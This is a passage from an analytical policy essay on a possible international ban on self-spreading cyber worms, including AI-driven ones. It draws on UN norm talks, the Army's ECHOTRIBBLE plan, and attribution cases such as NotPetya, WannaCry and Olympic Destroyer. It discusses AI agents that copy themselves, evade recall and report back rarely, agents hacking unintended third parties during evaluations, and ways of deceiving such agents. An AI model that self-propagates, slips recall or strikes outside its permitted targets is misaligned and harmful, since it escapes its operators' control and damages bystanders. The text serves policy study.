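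Spreading alone is explicitly not a violation of the norm. Kaminska and colleagues compare NotPetya's code with Stuxnet's and conclude that Stuxnet complied, although it reached more than 100,000 computers, because its payload activated only on its intended targets. They do not explain how to treat a worm such as Slammer, which had no payload. If the norm concerns only payloads, it does not cover Slammer. If it concerns all damage, states would also have to limit the traffic their worms create, and the best way to do that is to limit how far they spread.

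The argument made by Kaminska and colleagues is harder to apply to an AI worm. It depends on the programmers' decisions determining what the malware does later, and a worm with a model inside makes some of those decisions itself. A review of the design would therefore reveal the worm's instructions but less about how it would act. Kaminska and colleagues considered the debate about AI in cyberattacks relatively overhyped because ordinary automation was enough for most attackers, which was a reasonable view in 2021.

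One reply is to apply the norm more strictly, so that a state may not release a worm unless the worm's limits work whatever the model does. Few AI worms would meet that standard with current methods for controlling models. In practice, the rule would be close to a ban on releasing them, though states would still argue about whether particular limits were good enough.

### Automation in the United Nations talks

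Diplomats had a chance to address automated attacks soon after NotPetya. From 2019 to 2021, a UN open-ended working group, which any member state could join, discussed how states should behave in cyberspace. In January 2020, Switzerland told the group that most cyber operations had been precise, but that attackers had recently used some tools indiscriminately and caused unintended harm.

Two early drafts of the group's report listed the "pursuit of increasing automation and autonomy" in cyber operations as a specific concern. Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands supported keeping it. The Dutch government gave the clearest reason, arguing that operations that act and develop independently are outside the control of those who launched them, so nobody can ensure that they will comply with international law or agreed norms. That description closely fits the AI worm that researchers built six years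 later.

The final report of March 2021 left out the concern about automation. The group worked by consensus, so a few objections could keep a sentence out of the text. The concern went instead into the chair's separate summary, which covered topics that several states had raised but not all had accepted. *Existing and potential threats*, a 2026 study by Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that the report also omitted or toned down other threats, including disinformation, election interference and the stockpiling of software flaws.

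A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. AI became a larger topic after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and countries including El Salvador, Germany, Czechia, Japan and France raised the danger of systems that make decisions autonomously. China, Russia and a group of states that Nicaragua spoke for objected that other United Nations bodies should handle AI. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe this as a dispute about the group's mandate. It still matters for a ban on worms, because China and Russia would have to agree to one and were reluctant even to discuss AI in the forum for cyber norms.

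In its final report, adopted in July 2025, the second group expressed concern about ransomware, wipers (malware that erases data) and trojans (malware disguised as something harmless), but did not list worms. In the passage on AI, the group said that language models have made malicious activity easier, including through "AI-generated malware and deep fakes". This refers to people using AI to write malware, not to malware that carries a model and chooses its own attacks.

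The United Nations report says that states can develop further norms over time while carrying out the existing eleven. It also records that governments had made several proposals for new norms and were still discussing them.

Those discussions have moved to the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent forum for talks between states. Its first full meeting took place in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026, a month after Guan and colleagues published their experiment. UNIDIR's summary of the meeting, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, reports that states including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws, speeds up attacks and helps less capable attackers. Its list of top concerns also includes ransomware, hackers acting for states, and commercial spying tools, but not worms.

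Some participants again asked the forum not to duplicate work on AI elsewhere in the United Nations. But the forum now has a group, led jointly by Australia and Egypt, on emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. A government could propose a norm against AI worms there, though the proposal would need consensus, the same requirement that kept automation out of the 2021 report.

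## What states would give up, and whether AI changes it

In a forum that works by consensus, one government that valued worms highly could block a ban. The argument's second premise is that few governments would want to, because a state loses little by renouncing worms. Under the mechanism-based wording, a state could still break into networks by hand, let a central AI model direct thousands of intrusions, and sabotage power stations one at a time. It would give up a way to reach machines that its hackers cannot reach from outside, and a way to keep an attack growing without more staff, more servers or contact with the attackers.

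### Why worms suit most states badly

Blowback is the best-known reason for restraint. A worm that exploits common software can spread to allies and to companies in the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did in Russia. A destructive attack may also lead other governments to impose sanctions. Halstead and Righetti point out that states tolerate espionage in practice but not destructive attacks, so a team that can build a worm can usually use the same skills for spying at less risk.

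A worm also uses up its exploit, because each infected machine is another chance for a security firm to find the exploit and for the software's maker to patch the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each compromised machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to discovery. A spy who uses the exploit on 50 machines then has about a 5% chance of exposing it, compared with more than 99% for a worm that infects 5,000. Any state with a scarce exploit therefore has to weigh the value of one conspicuous outbreak against possibly years of undetected access.

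North Korea's record suggests that careful targeting also pays better. WannaCry raised about $250,000. According to Halstead and Righetti, North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in targeted attacks, though it may not manage to cash out all of the cryptocurrency. WannaCry would have earned more without its coding errors, but it would have needed over 300 times as much to match the bank theft. Ransoming thousands of small victims also takes more negotiation than ransoming a few rich ones.

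States have other weapons for causing destruction. Halstead and Righetti note that physical attacks often work better than cyberattacks, and that most states not at war do not want to cause widespread damage by any means.

### Russia since NotPetya

Russia is not known to have released a comparable worm since 2017, even though it began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Supporters of a ban could take this as evidence that a state with strong reasons to use worms can do without them. Halstead and Righetti think the collateral damage abroad and the losses inside Russia may have made it less willing to release another. They add that Russia may have lacked the technical means, or may have preferred to save its best exploits for spying. Their general point about physical weapons suggests that Russia may also have had less use for worms because missiles could do more damage.

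These explanations have different implications for a ban:

| Explanation | Cost to Russia of a ban | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash abroad and damage at home | Low | Worms that spare bystanders |
| No suitable exploit | Unknown, since Russia had no choice to make | AI that finds exploits |
| Exploits worth more for spying | Low while exploits are scarce | AI that makes them plentiful |
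| Missiles do more damage | Low | A target that missiles cannot reach |

The technical explanation could hold even for one of the world's most capable cyber powers. NotPetya used an exploit that leaked from an American agency, so it does not prove that Russia could have built an equally good one itself. Public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and several may be true. Three of the four would become weaker if AI improved in the right way, so the past nine years of apparent restraint are not a good guide to whether restraint will last.

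In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware called LameHug that used a language model to generate its commands after getting into a system, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*. Investigators linked it to APT28, a hacking group that Russia backs. An AI worm would need this component, although using a model in this way does not make a program a worm.

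### When spreading is worth the risk

The computers that controlled Iran's centrifuges had no connection to the Internet, so nobody could hack them directly from abroad. Stuxnet reached them by spreading, including on USB sticks that people carried between machines. Halstead and Righetti report that the sabotage may have delayed Iran's enrichment by several months. The malware cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, and the head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including human spies and mock centrifuges for testing.

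A government that spends this much on a worm evidently thinks it worth having. But most of the money went on other things, and a state that had renounced worms could still ask a spy to plug in a USB stick, if the spy could get to the right computer. Stuxnet's makers did not need a spy to get that close, because an unsuspecting employee could carry the worm the last part of the way.

States would also lose some of their ability to spy. Halstead and Righetti mention Flame, malware with worm-like features that an attacker used for espionage in the Middle East. A ban on self-propagation would forbid such tools even though they destroy nothing.

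War changes the calculation more. A state that is already bombing its enemy has less to lose from diplomatic protests, and may want to disrupt a whole country at once, which worms do well. Halstead and Righetti consider active conflict one of the main circumstances in which a state might release a worm. A promise that was easy to keep in peacetime could then become hard to keep when other states most needed it to hold.

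Dubber and Lazar add that states might want autonomous cyber agents as a deterrent. They argue that states already threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water through cyberspace, and that an agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating even if an enemy had killed the country's leaders or cut off its communications. This might appeal most to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. An agent with copies in many networks would suit this purpose because no single strike could destroy it. But a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, and an enemy who knows about hidden copies will search for them. Dubber and Lazar name no state that has built such a system.

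Heavily sanctioned states have less to fear from further punishment, but they might not lose much by giving up worms. North Korea, the clearest example, has made far more money without worms than with them.

### An American plan for self-copying agents

The United States Army is now seeking a tool, ECHOTRIBBLE, that a ban might forbid. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes slides that Army Cyber Command and its partners showed to companies in June 2026. In their example, someone loads the software onto one laptop. It then looks for more devices on the laptop's network and builds a separate version of itself for each type of device, including an Apple tablet and a Windows computer. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work with "minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which are disconnected from other networks. Companies submitted 65 white papers, and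 the Army's assessors chose one bid in October. A prototype was due around November 23.

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents that the Army circulated to possible contractors. In one, the Army said it wanted the programme mainly for offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently. According to a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), the agents would report back as little as possible and delete themselves when finished. The Army could give them "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack.

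Software like this would probably meet the four conditions for self-propagation in an enemy's network, since in the laptop example it finds the other devices itself. It would not meet them if officers had to list every device in advance. Fei's narrower limit, on worms aimed at civilian systems and critical infrastructure, might allow the software, so the Army would lose more under a general ban.

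ECHOTRIBBLE is the most direct evidence against the premise that self-propagation is nearly worthless, because it shows a leading military seeking it. ECHOTRIBBLE is only a plan for a prototype, and armies explore many weapons they never use. The Army might also settle for agents that attack only listed machines. Even so, the plan makes it harder to argue that the United States would give up self-propagation without asking for something in return.

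### A survey of who would release a worm

Halstead and Righetti tried to quantify willingness through a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. The figures below come from the second of two waves, held in December 2025 and January 2026. Four cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, answered.

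The question was how likely it was that at least one actor in a class would be willing, within a year, to launch a data-damaging worm if it were able to. These are the median answers, with the authors' own estimates:

| Class of actor | Authors | 4 experts | 13 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
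| State teams of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The last row covers the strongest states, such as the United States, China and Russia. The row above it covers states such as North Korea and Iran.

The table gives the chance that at least one actor in each group would act, so its figures depend on the size of the group. The survey's respondents put the number of professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000 and the number of top cyber states at about five. If there are 10,000 professionals, all equally willing and deciding independently, an 85% chance that at least one would act means a chance of about 0.02% for each. On the same assumptions, 3% for five states means about 0.6% for each. An individual state would then be about thirty times as willing as an individual hacker, although the table seems to show the opposite. Halstead and Righetti say in hindsight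 that they should have made the number of actors a separate part of their model.

With four experts, the median is the average of the middle two answers, so one person changing their mind could move it by many points. Even if the four had been chosen at random from all cybersecurity experts, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that the profession's median view lay outside the range of their answers. But Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. There were more superforecasters, but they were answering an unusual question about a hypothetical ability, with no prospect of anyone scoring their forecasts. Across the whole sample, estimates for every class ranged from near zero to more than 60%.

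History also provides little evidence about the rate. The 3% estimate for the strongest states rests largely on one case in 26 years, NotPetya, which gives a rate of about 4% a year. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1% to about 21% a year, which easily includes both the 3% and the 5%. The experts' 35% lies outside it, so they must have thought either that the past understates how willing states were or that something has changed since.

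All three sets of estimates put hobbyists at the top and the strongest states at the bottom, so the survey can support a ranking, but not a precise figure for any state. The exact figure matters for a treaty meant to last because, if the chance stayed the same each year, 3% a year would add up to about 26% over a decade, and 35% a year to about 99%.

Even an accurate figure would show only part of what states would give up, because the survey covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. It leaves out Stuxnet and Flame, the kinds of worm that a careful state might value most. A low figure suggests that the strongest states would lose little by agreeing to a ban, but also that the ban would prevent few releases by those states, since they would seldom have released a destructive worm anyway.

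### The argument that AI reverses the premise

So far, worms have been hard to aim. If AI made them easy to aim, renunciation might stop being cheap. The argument goes like this:

1. States avoid worms largely because worms harm bystanders, which leads to blowback and diplomatic trouble.
2. An ordinary worm can spare bystanders only by using tests that its programmers write in advance. Stuxnet's test worked because Iran's centrifuges used unusual equipment, but an army's laptops look much like anyone else's.
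3. An AI agent can inspect a machine as a human hacker would. It can read file names, e-mail addresses and documents, and work out who probably owns the machine.
4. It can then attack machines that belong to the target and delete itself from the others.
5. Bystanders come to little harm, so the attacker has little reason for restraint.
6. A ban would now deprive the state of an accurate weapon.

The first step depends on why states have held back, and the Russian case doesn't settle that. The third is plausible, but its support comes more from analogy than from experiment. Guan and colleagues' worm inspected machines for weaknesses and did not try to identify their owners.

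Dubber and Lazar give one reason to expect agents to do well. They think cyberspace is easier for a machine to interpret because computers communicate through well-specified protocols that label each packet of data, while sensors on a battlefield produce ambiguous images. The labels help an agent tell a mail server from a printer. But the distinction that matters for a worm is between an army's mail server and a hospital's, and the labels help much less with that, especially if both rent space from the same cloud company.

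### A small error rate over many machines

Suppose that an AI worm enters 100,000 machines that do not belong to its target and wrongly identifies only 0.1% of them as targets. It would still attack 100 of them:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

The 0.1% error rate is illustrative. A human analyst with that rate would seem very reliable, but few analysts make 100,000 such decisions in one operation.

The proportion of wrong strikes depends on how rare the targets are. If the worm also reaches 500 real targets and recognises 99% of them, it makes about 495 correct strikes and 100 wrong ones, so roughly one strike in six hits a bystander. With only 50 real targets, about two in three strikes hit bystanders. Narrowing the target therefore does not lower the proportion of wrong strikes unless the worm also visits fewer machines or makes fewer mistakes.

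An average of 100 wrong strikes could also come from rare but much larger mistakes. Every copy of the worm runs the same model, so whatever confuses one copy is likely to confuse the others. A 1% chance of mistaking a hospital group's entire network of 10,000 machines for an army's would give the same average of 100, but when that mistake happened, the worm would shut down every hospital in the group. If the copies' mistakes were independent, the number of wrong strikes would usually fall between 80 and 120, scattered across many owners.

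Testing could reduce this risk, but it would take many tests. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, a state would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a mistake. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than 0.001%, or one wrong strike in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. Guan and colleagues' network had 33 machines, while a state's test machines would also have to resemble the real ones, including those of companies and countries that the planners had never thought about.

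A state might still use such a worm. A hundred wrong strikes is very few compared with NotPetya's 670,000 infected machines, and a general at war might consider the attack remarkably clean. AI could make worms far more discriminating than NotPetya, even if they were still much less reliable than their makers claimed. The argument for reversal depends only on worms becoming more discriminating, because it is about what states want, regardless of what bystanders deserve.

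Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes agents that hacked into third parties during cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026. These incidents give some idea of how identification can fail, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times agents could have attacked the wrong system and did not. The agents were also being tested, and a military would presumably put more work into specifying what its weapon should not attack.

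### Harm to the machines in between

A worm usually has to break into a machine to find out who owns it. This weakens the fourth step of the argument, because the owner of a machine that the worm then spares has still suffered an intrusion, and the attempt may have crashed a program or changed a setting. A government that found foreign military software in its hospitals might not believe that the software was only passing through.

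A worm can do harm just by spreading, as Slammer did. Halstead and Righetti list Sasser as another worm that did damage only through its traffic, and they expect victims to recover from such worms faster than from worms that destroy data. An AI worm may also have to copy a model of many gigabytes or use bystanders' graphics processors to run it. Even an agent that never misidentified a target could slow down or overload the machines it used along the way.

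Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, raised this problem about ECHOTRIBBLE. Bot Mutiny reports that he accepted that the agents might hit their target but asked what path they would take. For example, an enemy might run its attacks through an American water utility's computers, and an agent pursuing the enemy might disable the utility as well.

A worm that enters only the target's machines avoids most of the harm to bystanders, but it can no longer use other people's machines to reach places the attacker cannot, and hackers directing a central AI model could often do the same job. Letting it spread through bystanders' machines keeps the reach that makes it worth having, but also much of the blowback. The main exception is a closed military network, where every machine may be a fair target and the worm has few routes out. A self-copying agent would also be hardest to replace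 there, because outsiders cannot easily get in.

### Deceiving the agent

Tests measure an agent's error rate when nobody is trying to cause errors. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that an enemy could feed an agent deceptive or malformed inputs, which might lead it to mistake harmless traffic for a target. They also suggest that defenders corrupt the data the agent relies on or set up honeypots, decoy systems that would lure it into installing itself where defenders could study it.

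A worm that decides whom to attack by reading the files it finds could be deceived in two ways. An army could fill its computers with patient records so that the worm took them for a hospital's and left. Someone could also plant an army's documents on a neutral country's computers so that the worm attacked that country. A third party that wanted a war between two states would have a strong reason to try the second.

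Ordinary malware has a similar weakness, because some of it checks simple facts about a machine, such as its time zone, that defenders can also fake. Defenders can read an ordinary program's code to see exactly what it checks, but with an AI agent they would have to experiment. A captured copy would make that easy. If the model is open-weight, they could show it thousands of false documents on their own computers until they found some that reliably fooled it. The attacker would not know that the defenders had succeeded until the worm began to behave strangely, and perhaps not even then if it reported back as seldom as ECHOTRIBBLE's designers intend.

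### Calling the agent back

A government can order a bomber to turn round, and it can tell its hackers to stop if a ceasefire begins or someone notices that the target list is out of date. A worm on disconnected machines cannot receive such an order, and one designed for stealth may check for orders only rarely. The state that released it would then have to find and remove the copies one by one, just as defenders would.

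Self-deletion would help, but unlike target recognition it has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a worm has 100,000 copies and 99.9% delete themselves on time. The remaining 100 would be a minor nuisance if they did nothing, but if they kept spreading and doubled every three days, there would be more than 100,000 again after 30 days. Even a single remaining copy would need only about 50 days to reach that number. Accurate target recognition does not solve this, because a worm can correctly identify an enemy barracks and still attack it a month after the war has ended.

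*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* notes that people who use malware obtained elsewhere or written without human review may not fully understand how it behaves, how long it will last, or how others could exploit it. Operators of an agent that writes its own code on each machine would face a similar problem, even if they had carefully reviewed the original code.

### How AI changes the alternatives

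AI could also weaken a reason for restraint other than blowback, the fear of losing a secret exploit by using it. A state would not risk this with a worm that gets in through default passwords and published flaws, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. AI may also make new exploits easier to find. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median expert predicted 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative. A state with plenty of exploits would have less reason to save them for spying, although defenders could use the same models to find and patch the flaws.

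But AI also improves the methods that a ban would still allow. Worms used to appeal to attackers mainly because they could attack thousands of machines without thousands of hackers. A central AI model can now do some of that too, and its operators can watch it, correct it and switch it off. AI may therefore make worms easier to give up for targets connected to the Internet. A ban would mostly hamper operations against networks that the attacker cannot reach from outside or expects to lose contact with. Those are the "air-gapped" and "contested" systems that the Army named in its requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE.

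Governments will decide based on what they expect from the technology, and they may expect too much. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to adopt AI agents rapidly for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Dubber and Lazar think that competition will push states to field autonomous agents before testing them properly. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes military use of AI in offensive operations as still at an early stage, but doubts that the main powers will accept meaningful limits on it. If officials believe that a well-aimed worm is two years away, they will count it as part of what a ban would make them give up, whether or not anyone can build one.

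## What evidence a spreading worm leaves, and whom it identifies

A government that finds worms useful might still keep a promise not to release them if it expected to be caught. Catching it means establishing whether there was a worm, whether its makers built it to spread without limit, who released it, and whether a state directed them. People often call all four questions attribution, but each needs different evidence, held by different people.

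| Question | Best evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a worm? | Infected machines, unusual traffic | Victims and security firms |
| Was it built to spread without limit? | A captured copy | Anyone who obtains the copy |
| Who released it? | Accounts, servers and tools that also appear in other operations | Technology companies and police |
| Did a state direct them? | Intercepted orders, informants, employment records | Intelligence agencies |

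### Noticing the worm

People noticed WannaCry within hours. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, described the first day in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). Partners in the Asia-Pacific region were the first to report something unusual, and European partners sent more information as the worm moved west. By nine that evening, more than 30 companies had joined Manfra's calls. Victims could detect the worm without an inspector because it displayed a ransom demand on their screens.

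Malware called fast16 took much longer to find. Attackers used it in 2005, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, but the security company SentinelOne identified it only in 2026. It made software for high-precision calculations give slightly wrong results, and it copied itself between machines. SentinelOne's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), think the attackers wanted the same errors across an entire facility. Spreading probably helped hide the sabotage, since an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second computer would have got the same wrong answer. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) says it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that the target was Iran.

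The premise was that somebody eventually finds a copy of a worm. Somebody did find fast16, but only after 21 years, when most of the officials who approved it had probably retired. A risk of exposure that distant would deter very few people. Nobody knows how many similar worms remain undiscovered. The premise is therefore sound for worms that cross the Internet or wreck computers, but weak for a quiet worm inside one facility. A quiet worm does less harm to bystanders, but the mechanism-based clause would ban it too.

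By the time people notice a worm, even quickly, it is already on their machines and has often done damage. An outbreak also provides no information about the worms a state still has in storage. A ban on use doesn't require that information, because storing a worm would not breach it. But a government that had given up its own worms would have no assurance that a rival couldn't release one the next day.

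### What a captured copy shows

Kaminska and colleagues compared NotPetya with Stuxnet to show how investigators could judge whether a state had followed their proposed norm on indiscriminate operations. They looked at how each worm entered its first networks, how it spread, and what triggered its payload.

NotPetya's makers stole an administrator's login details at M.E.Doc, took over the server that sent out updates to the accounting program, and added a back door to one update. M.E.Doc was the most popular accounting program in Ukraine, and multinationals that did business there used it too, so the update gave the attackers a way into thousands of networks at once. Stuxnet's first version entered only one network, at the Natanz enrichment plant, where a mole carried it in on a USB stick after earlier visits to record how the plant's systems were set up. For a later version, the attackers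 infected five outside contractors who worked at Natanz and didn't know they had been infected.

Once inside, NotPetya spread in two ways. It extracted login details from a computer's memory with a modified version of Mimikatz, a free tool, and used them to log in to other machines through ordinary Windows management tools. It also carried EternalBlue, one of the exploits the National Security Agency had lost. The stolen login details let the worm into machines even if their owners had patched them against EternalBlue. Stuxnet also spread automatically through trusted networks. It reached the contractors' other customers from the contractors themselves, most likely on removable drives.

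The two worms differed most in what triggered their payloads. On every machine it infected, NotPetya irreversibly encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start, without checking whose machine it was. Stuxnet first looked for a particular type of Simatic industrial controller. If it found one, it checked for a frequency converter running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the range in which Natanz ran its centrifuges. It withheld its payload unless both checks succeeded. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its systems but suffered no damage.

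Unlike NotPetya, Stuxnet checked for its target before releasing its payload. Kaminska and colleagues conclude from this difference that only Stuxnet's makers designed their worm to discriminate between targets.

NotPetya looks worse than a merely clumsy weapon because the attackers had a way to tell their victims apart and still released a payload that did not use it. The back door in M.E.Doc collected the number that identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine. Kaminska and colleagues take this as evidence that the attackers expected to reach many organisations and wanted to know which ones.

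The finding about Stuxnet depends partly on evidence from outside the code. The story of the mole comes from a 2019 news report, published nine years after the worm was discovered. Kaminska and colleagues also infer from the payload's selectivity that the spread beyond Natanz was very probably unintended. But code is much weaker evidence of what a worm's makers expected than of what the worm will do on a given machine. Kaminska and colleagues mention in a footnote that the makers most likely could have deleted the worm from other systems and chose not to, so they may have foreseen the spread and accepted it.

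A ban with the mechanism-based wording would require less evidence, because investigators would only have to look at how the worm moved. Both Stuxnet and NotPetya would be in breach. Any competent laboratory with a copy could repeat the analysis without having to trust an intelligence agency. But investigators may not be able to tell from a captured copy whether a person had approved each target.

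### From outbreak to accusation

Finding out who released a worm takes longer, and telling the public takes longer still.

| Malware | Attack began | Formal public accusation | US criminal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | Britain, October 2017; United States, December 2017 | June 2018 |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | Britain and United States, February 15, 2018 | October 2020 |
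| Olympic Destroyer | February 9, 2018 | Britain and United States, October 19, 2020 | October 2020 |

The United States took about seven months to accuse North Korea over WannaCry, and Britain and the United States took nearly eight to make their accusations over NotPetya. Some of the delay was due to caution. The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack* cites a June 2017 Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had attributed WannaCry to North Korea, so analysts had an answer within weeks. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, defended the wait by arguing that the harm from a wrong accusation would have outweighed the benefit of a quick one.

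Spreading does not seem to make the culprit easier to name. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) lists nine operations by one unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the date Britain exposed each one. Exposure took from about four months, for an attack on Georgian websites, to just over four years, for a power cut in Ukraine. The worm NotPetya took eight months, which is the median. It was by far the most conspicuous of the nine, but Britain took longer to attribute it than an attempted hack of the Foreign Office. Nine cases is a small sample, and the list leaves out operations that nobody has attributed.

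In the WannaCry case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, investigators traced linked e-mail and social media accounts, aliases, accounts for storing stolen passwords, shared code, proxy services, and Internet addresses in North Korea and China, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Much of this evidence came from other operations, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. They tied WannaCry to the same people because its code resembled their other malware and because versions of it had spread through servers they used elsewhere.

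Investigators could identify the group because of its earlier activity. A team with no earlier record that released one worm and never contacted it again would leave them much less to match. Slammer, for example, sent no messages back to its author, who remains unknown. A worm's size also reveals little about who released it, since individual hackers probably released many of the early worms that Halstead and Righetti list. The origin of an exploit can mislead investigators, since WannaCry and NotPetya both carried American exploits but governments blamed them on two other countries.

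Neither the United States nor Israel has formally acknowledged the operation behind Stuxnet, the most famous worm. In 2012, newspapers citing anonymous officials tied it to both countries, which removed any remaining deniability, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say*. A Dutch newspaper took 16 years to identify the agent said to have brought the worm into Natanz, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*. Experts widely agree on who made Stuxnet, but that agreement has had few consequences for the makers.

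### On whose orders

At the WannaCry briefing, Bossert said the difficulty was working out "who is operating the keyboard and on whose behalf". He agreed with a reporter that an order from North Korea's leaders might not be visible in the code. The case for state direction rested on intermediaries who had carried out attacks for the government before, habits that analysts recognised from those attacks, and intelligence that Bossert would not share. Bossert also said that everything in North Korea happens at its leaders' direction, but this general claim about the country is not evidence about this operation.

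The Hill reports that Bossert said the intelligence pointed to Kim Jong Un having ordered the malware's release. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus Hutchins's suspicion, based on flaws in the code, that WannaCry leaked before it was ready. Outsiders can't tell which is right because they can examine the code but not the intelligence Bossert cited.

Britain was unusually clear about the limits of the technical evidence. In the UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the National Cyber Security Centre assesses that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, which Britain uses to mean a probability of 95% or more. The government then judged for itself, from that assessment and "the broader context", that the Kremlin was responsible.

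Once NotPetya was traced to the Russian military, attributing it to the Russian state was legally simple. Under the law of state responsibility, what a state's armed forces do in their official role counts as an act of the state, even if they exceed their orders. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses four named officers of developing parts of NotPetya, so if the charges are right, little more is needed to attribute the worm to Russia. Private hackers' acts count as the state's only in limited circumstances, mainly when the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Park worked for a front company affiliated, according to the complaint, with North Korean military intelligence. A state that planned to break a ban on worms would have good reason to use a company like that instead of its own officers.

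Other governments had enough evidence to impose penalties for both 2017 worms, as the fourth premise requires, but the penalties came late or were small. The European Union sanctioned the GRU unit over NotPetya in July 2020, three years after the attack. When reporters asked what North Korea would suffer for WannaCry, Bossert replied that there was not much room left to apply pressure. DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018) reports that the Kremlin "categorically" denied the NotPetya accusation and called it Russophobic.

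Bossert said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and joined the accusation over WannaCry. All five are close partners of the United States. China was not among them, although Bossert said the worm had hit people there badly. A ban between the United States and China would need evidence that convinces a government that does not usually trust the accuser.

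### Clues planted to mislead

On February 9, 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It wiped data and, like NotPetya, spread between machines using stolen passwords and ordinary Windows tools. Analysts soon found clues that suggested several different culprits.

Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, examined the clues in Olympic Destroyer. The malware checked for a file whose name resembled those in the malware from the Bangladesh bank theft. It also wiped large files in the same unusual way as malware from the Lazarus Group, the North Korean team to which American prosecutors say Park belonged. Other features resembled the work of two groups with supposed links to China. About 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by one of them, APT3, but that tool derived from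 Mimikatz, which anyone can download. The malware also loaded pieces of the public EternalBlue code but never used them. Talos concluded that researchers could not identify the attacker from the software alone.

The Russian security company Kaspersky then proved that somebody had forged one of the best clues. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called a Rich header, that lists the tools used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware and indicated Visual Studio 6, which dates from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found a second version of the component, apparently built less than two hours after the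 attack on the hotels, with a genuine header. The attackers seem to have forgotten to fake it in their hurry.

Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but did not identify anyone else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the true origin "still an open question", though it noted some habits previously seen in a Russian-speaking group. Britain and the United States formally blamed the GRU 32 months after the attack. Britain also said the GRU unit had tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

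Planted clues reduce the value of genuine ones too. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a certain group released a worm, and then find code that resembles the group's. Suppose such code would turn up 90% of the time if the group were guilty and 5% of the time by coincidence if it were not. The probability of guilt rises to about 82%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

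If half of all other attackers would plant that code to frame the group, the 0.05 becomes 0.5 and the probability rises only to about 31%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why hard-to-fake evidence, such as an intercepted order, matters much more than a resemblance. Talos also warned that the real attacker can cite one analyst's mistaken accusation in its defence.

### Forensics of an AI worm

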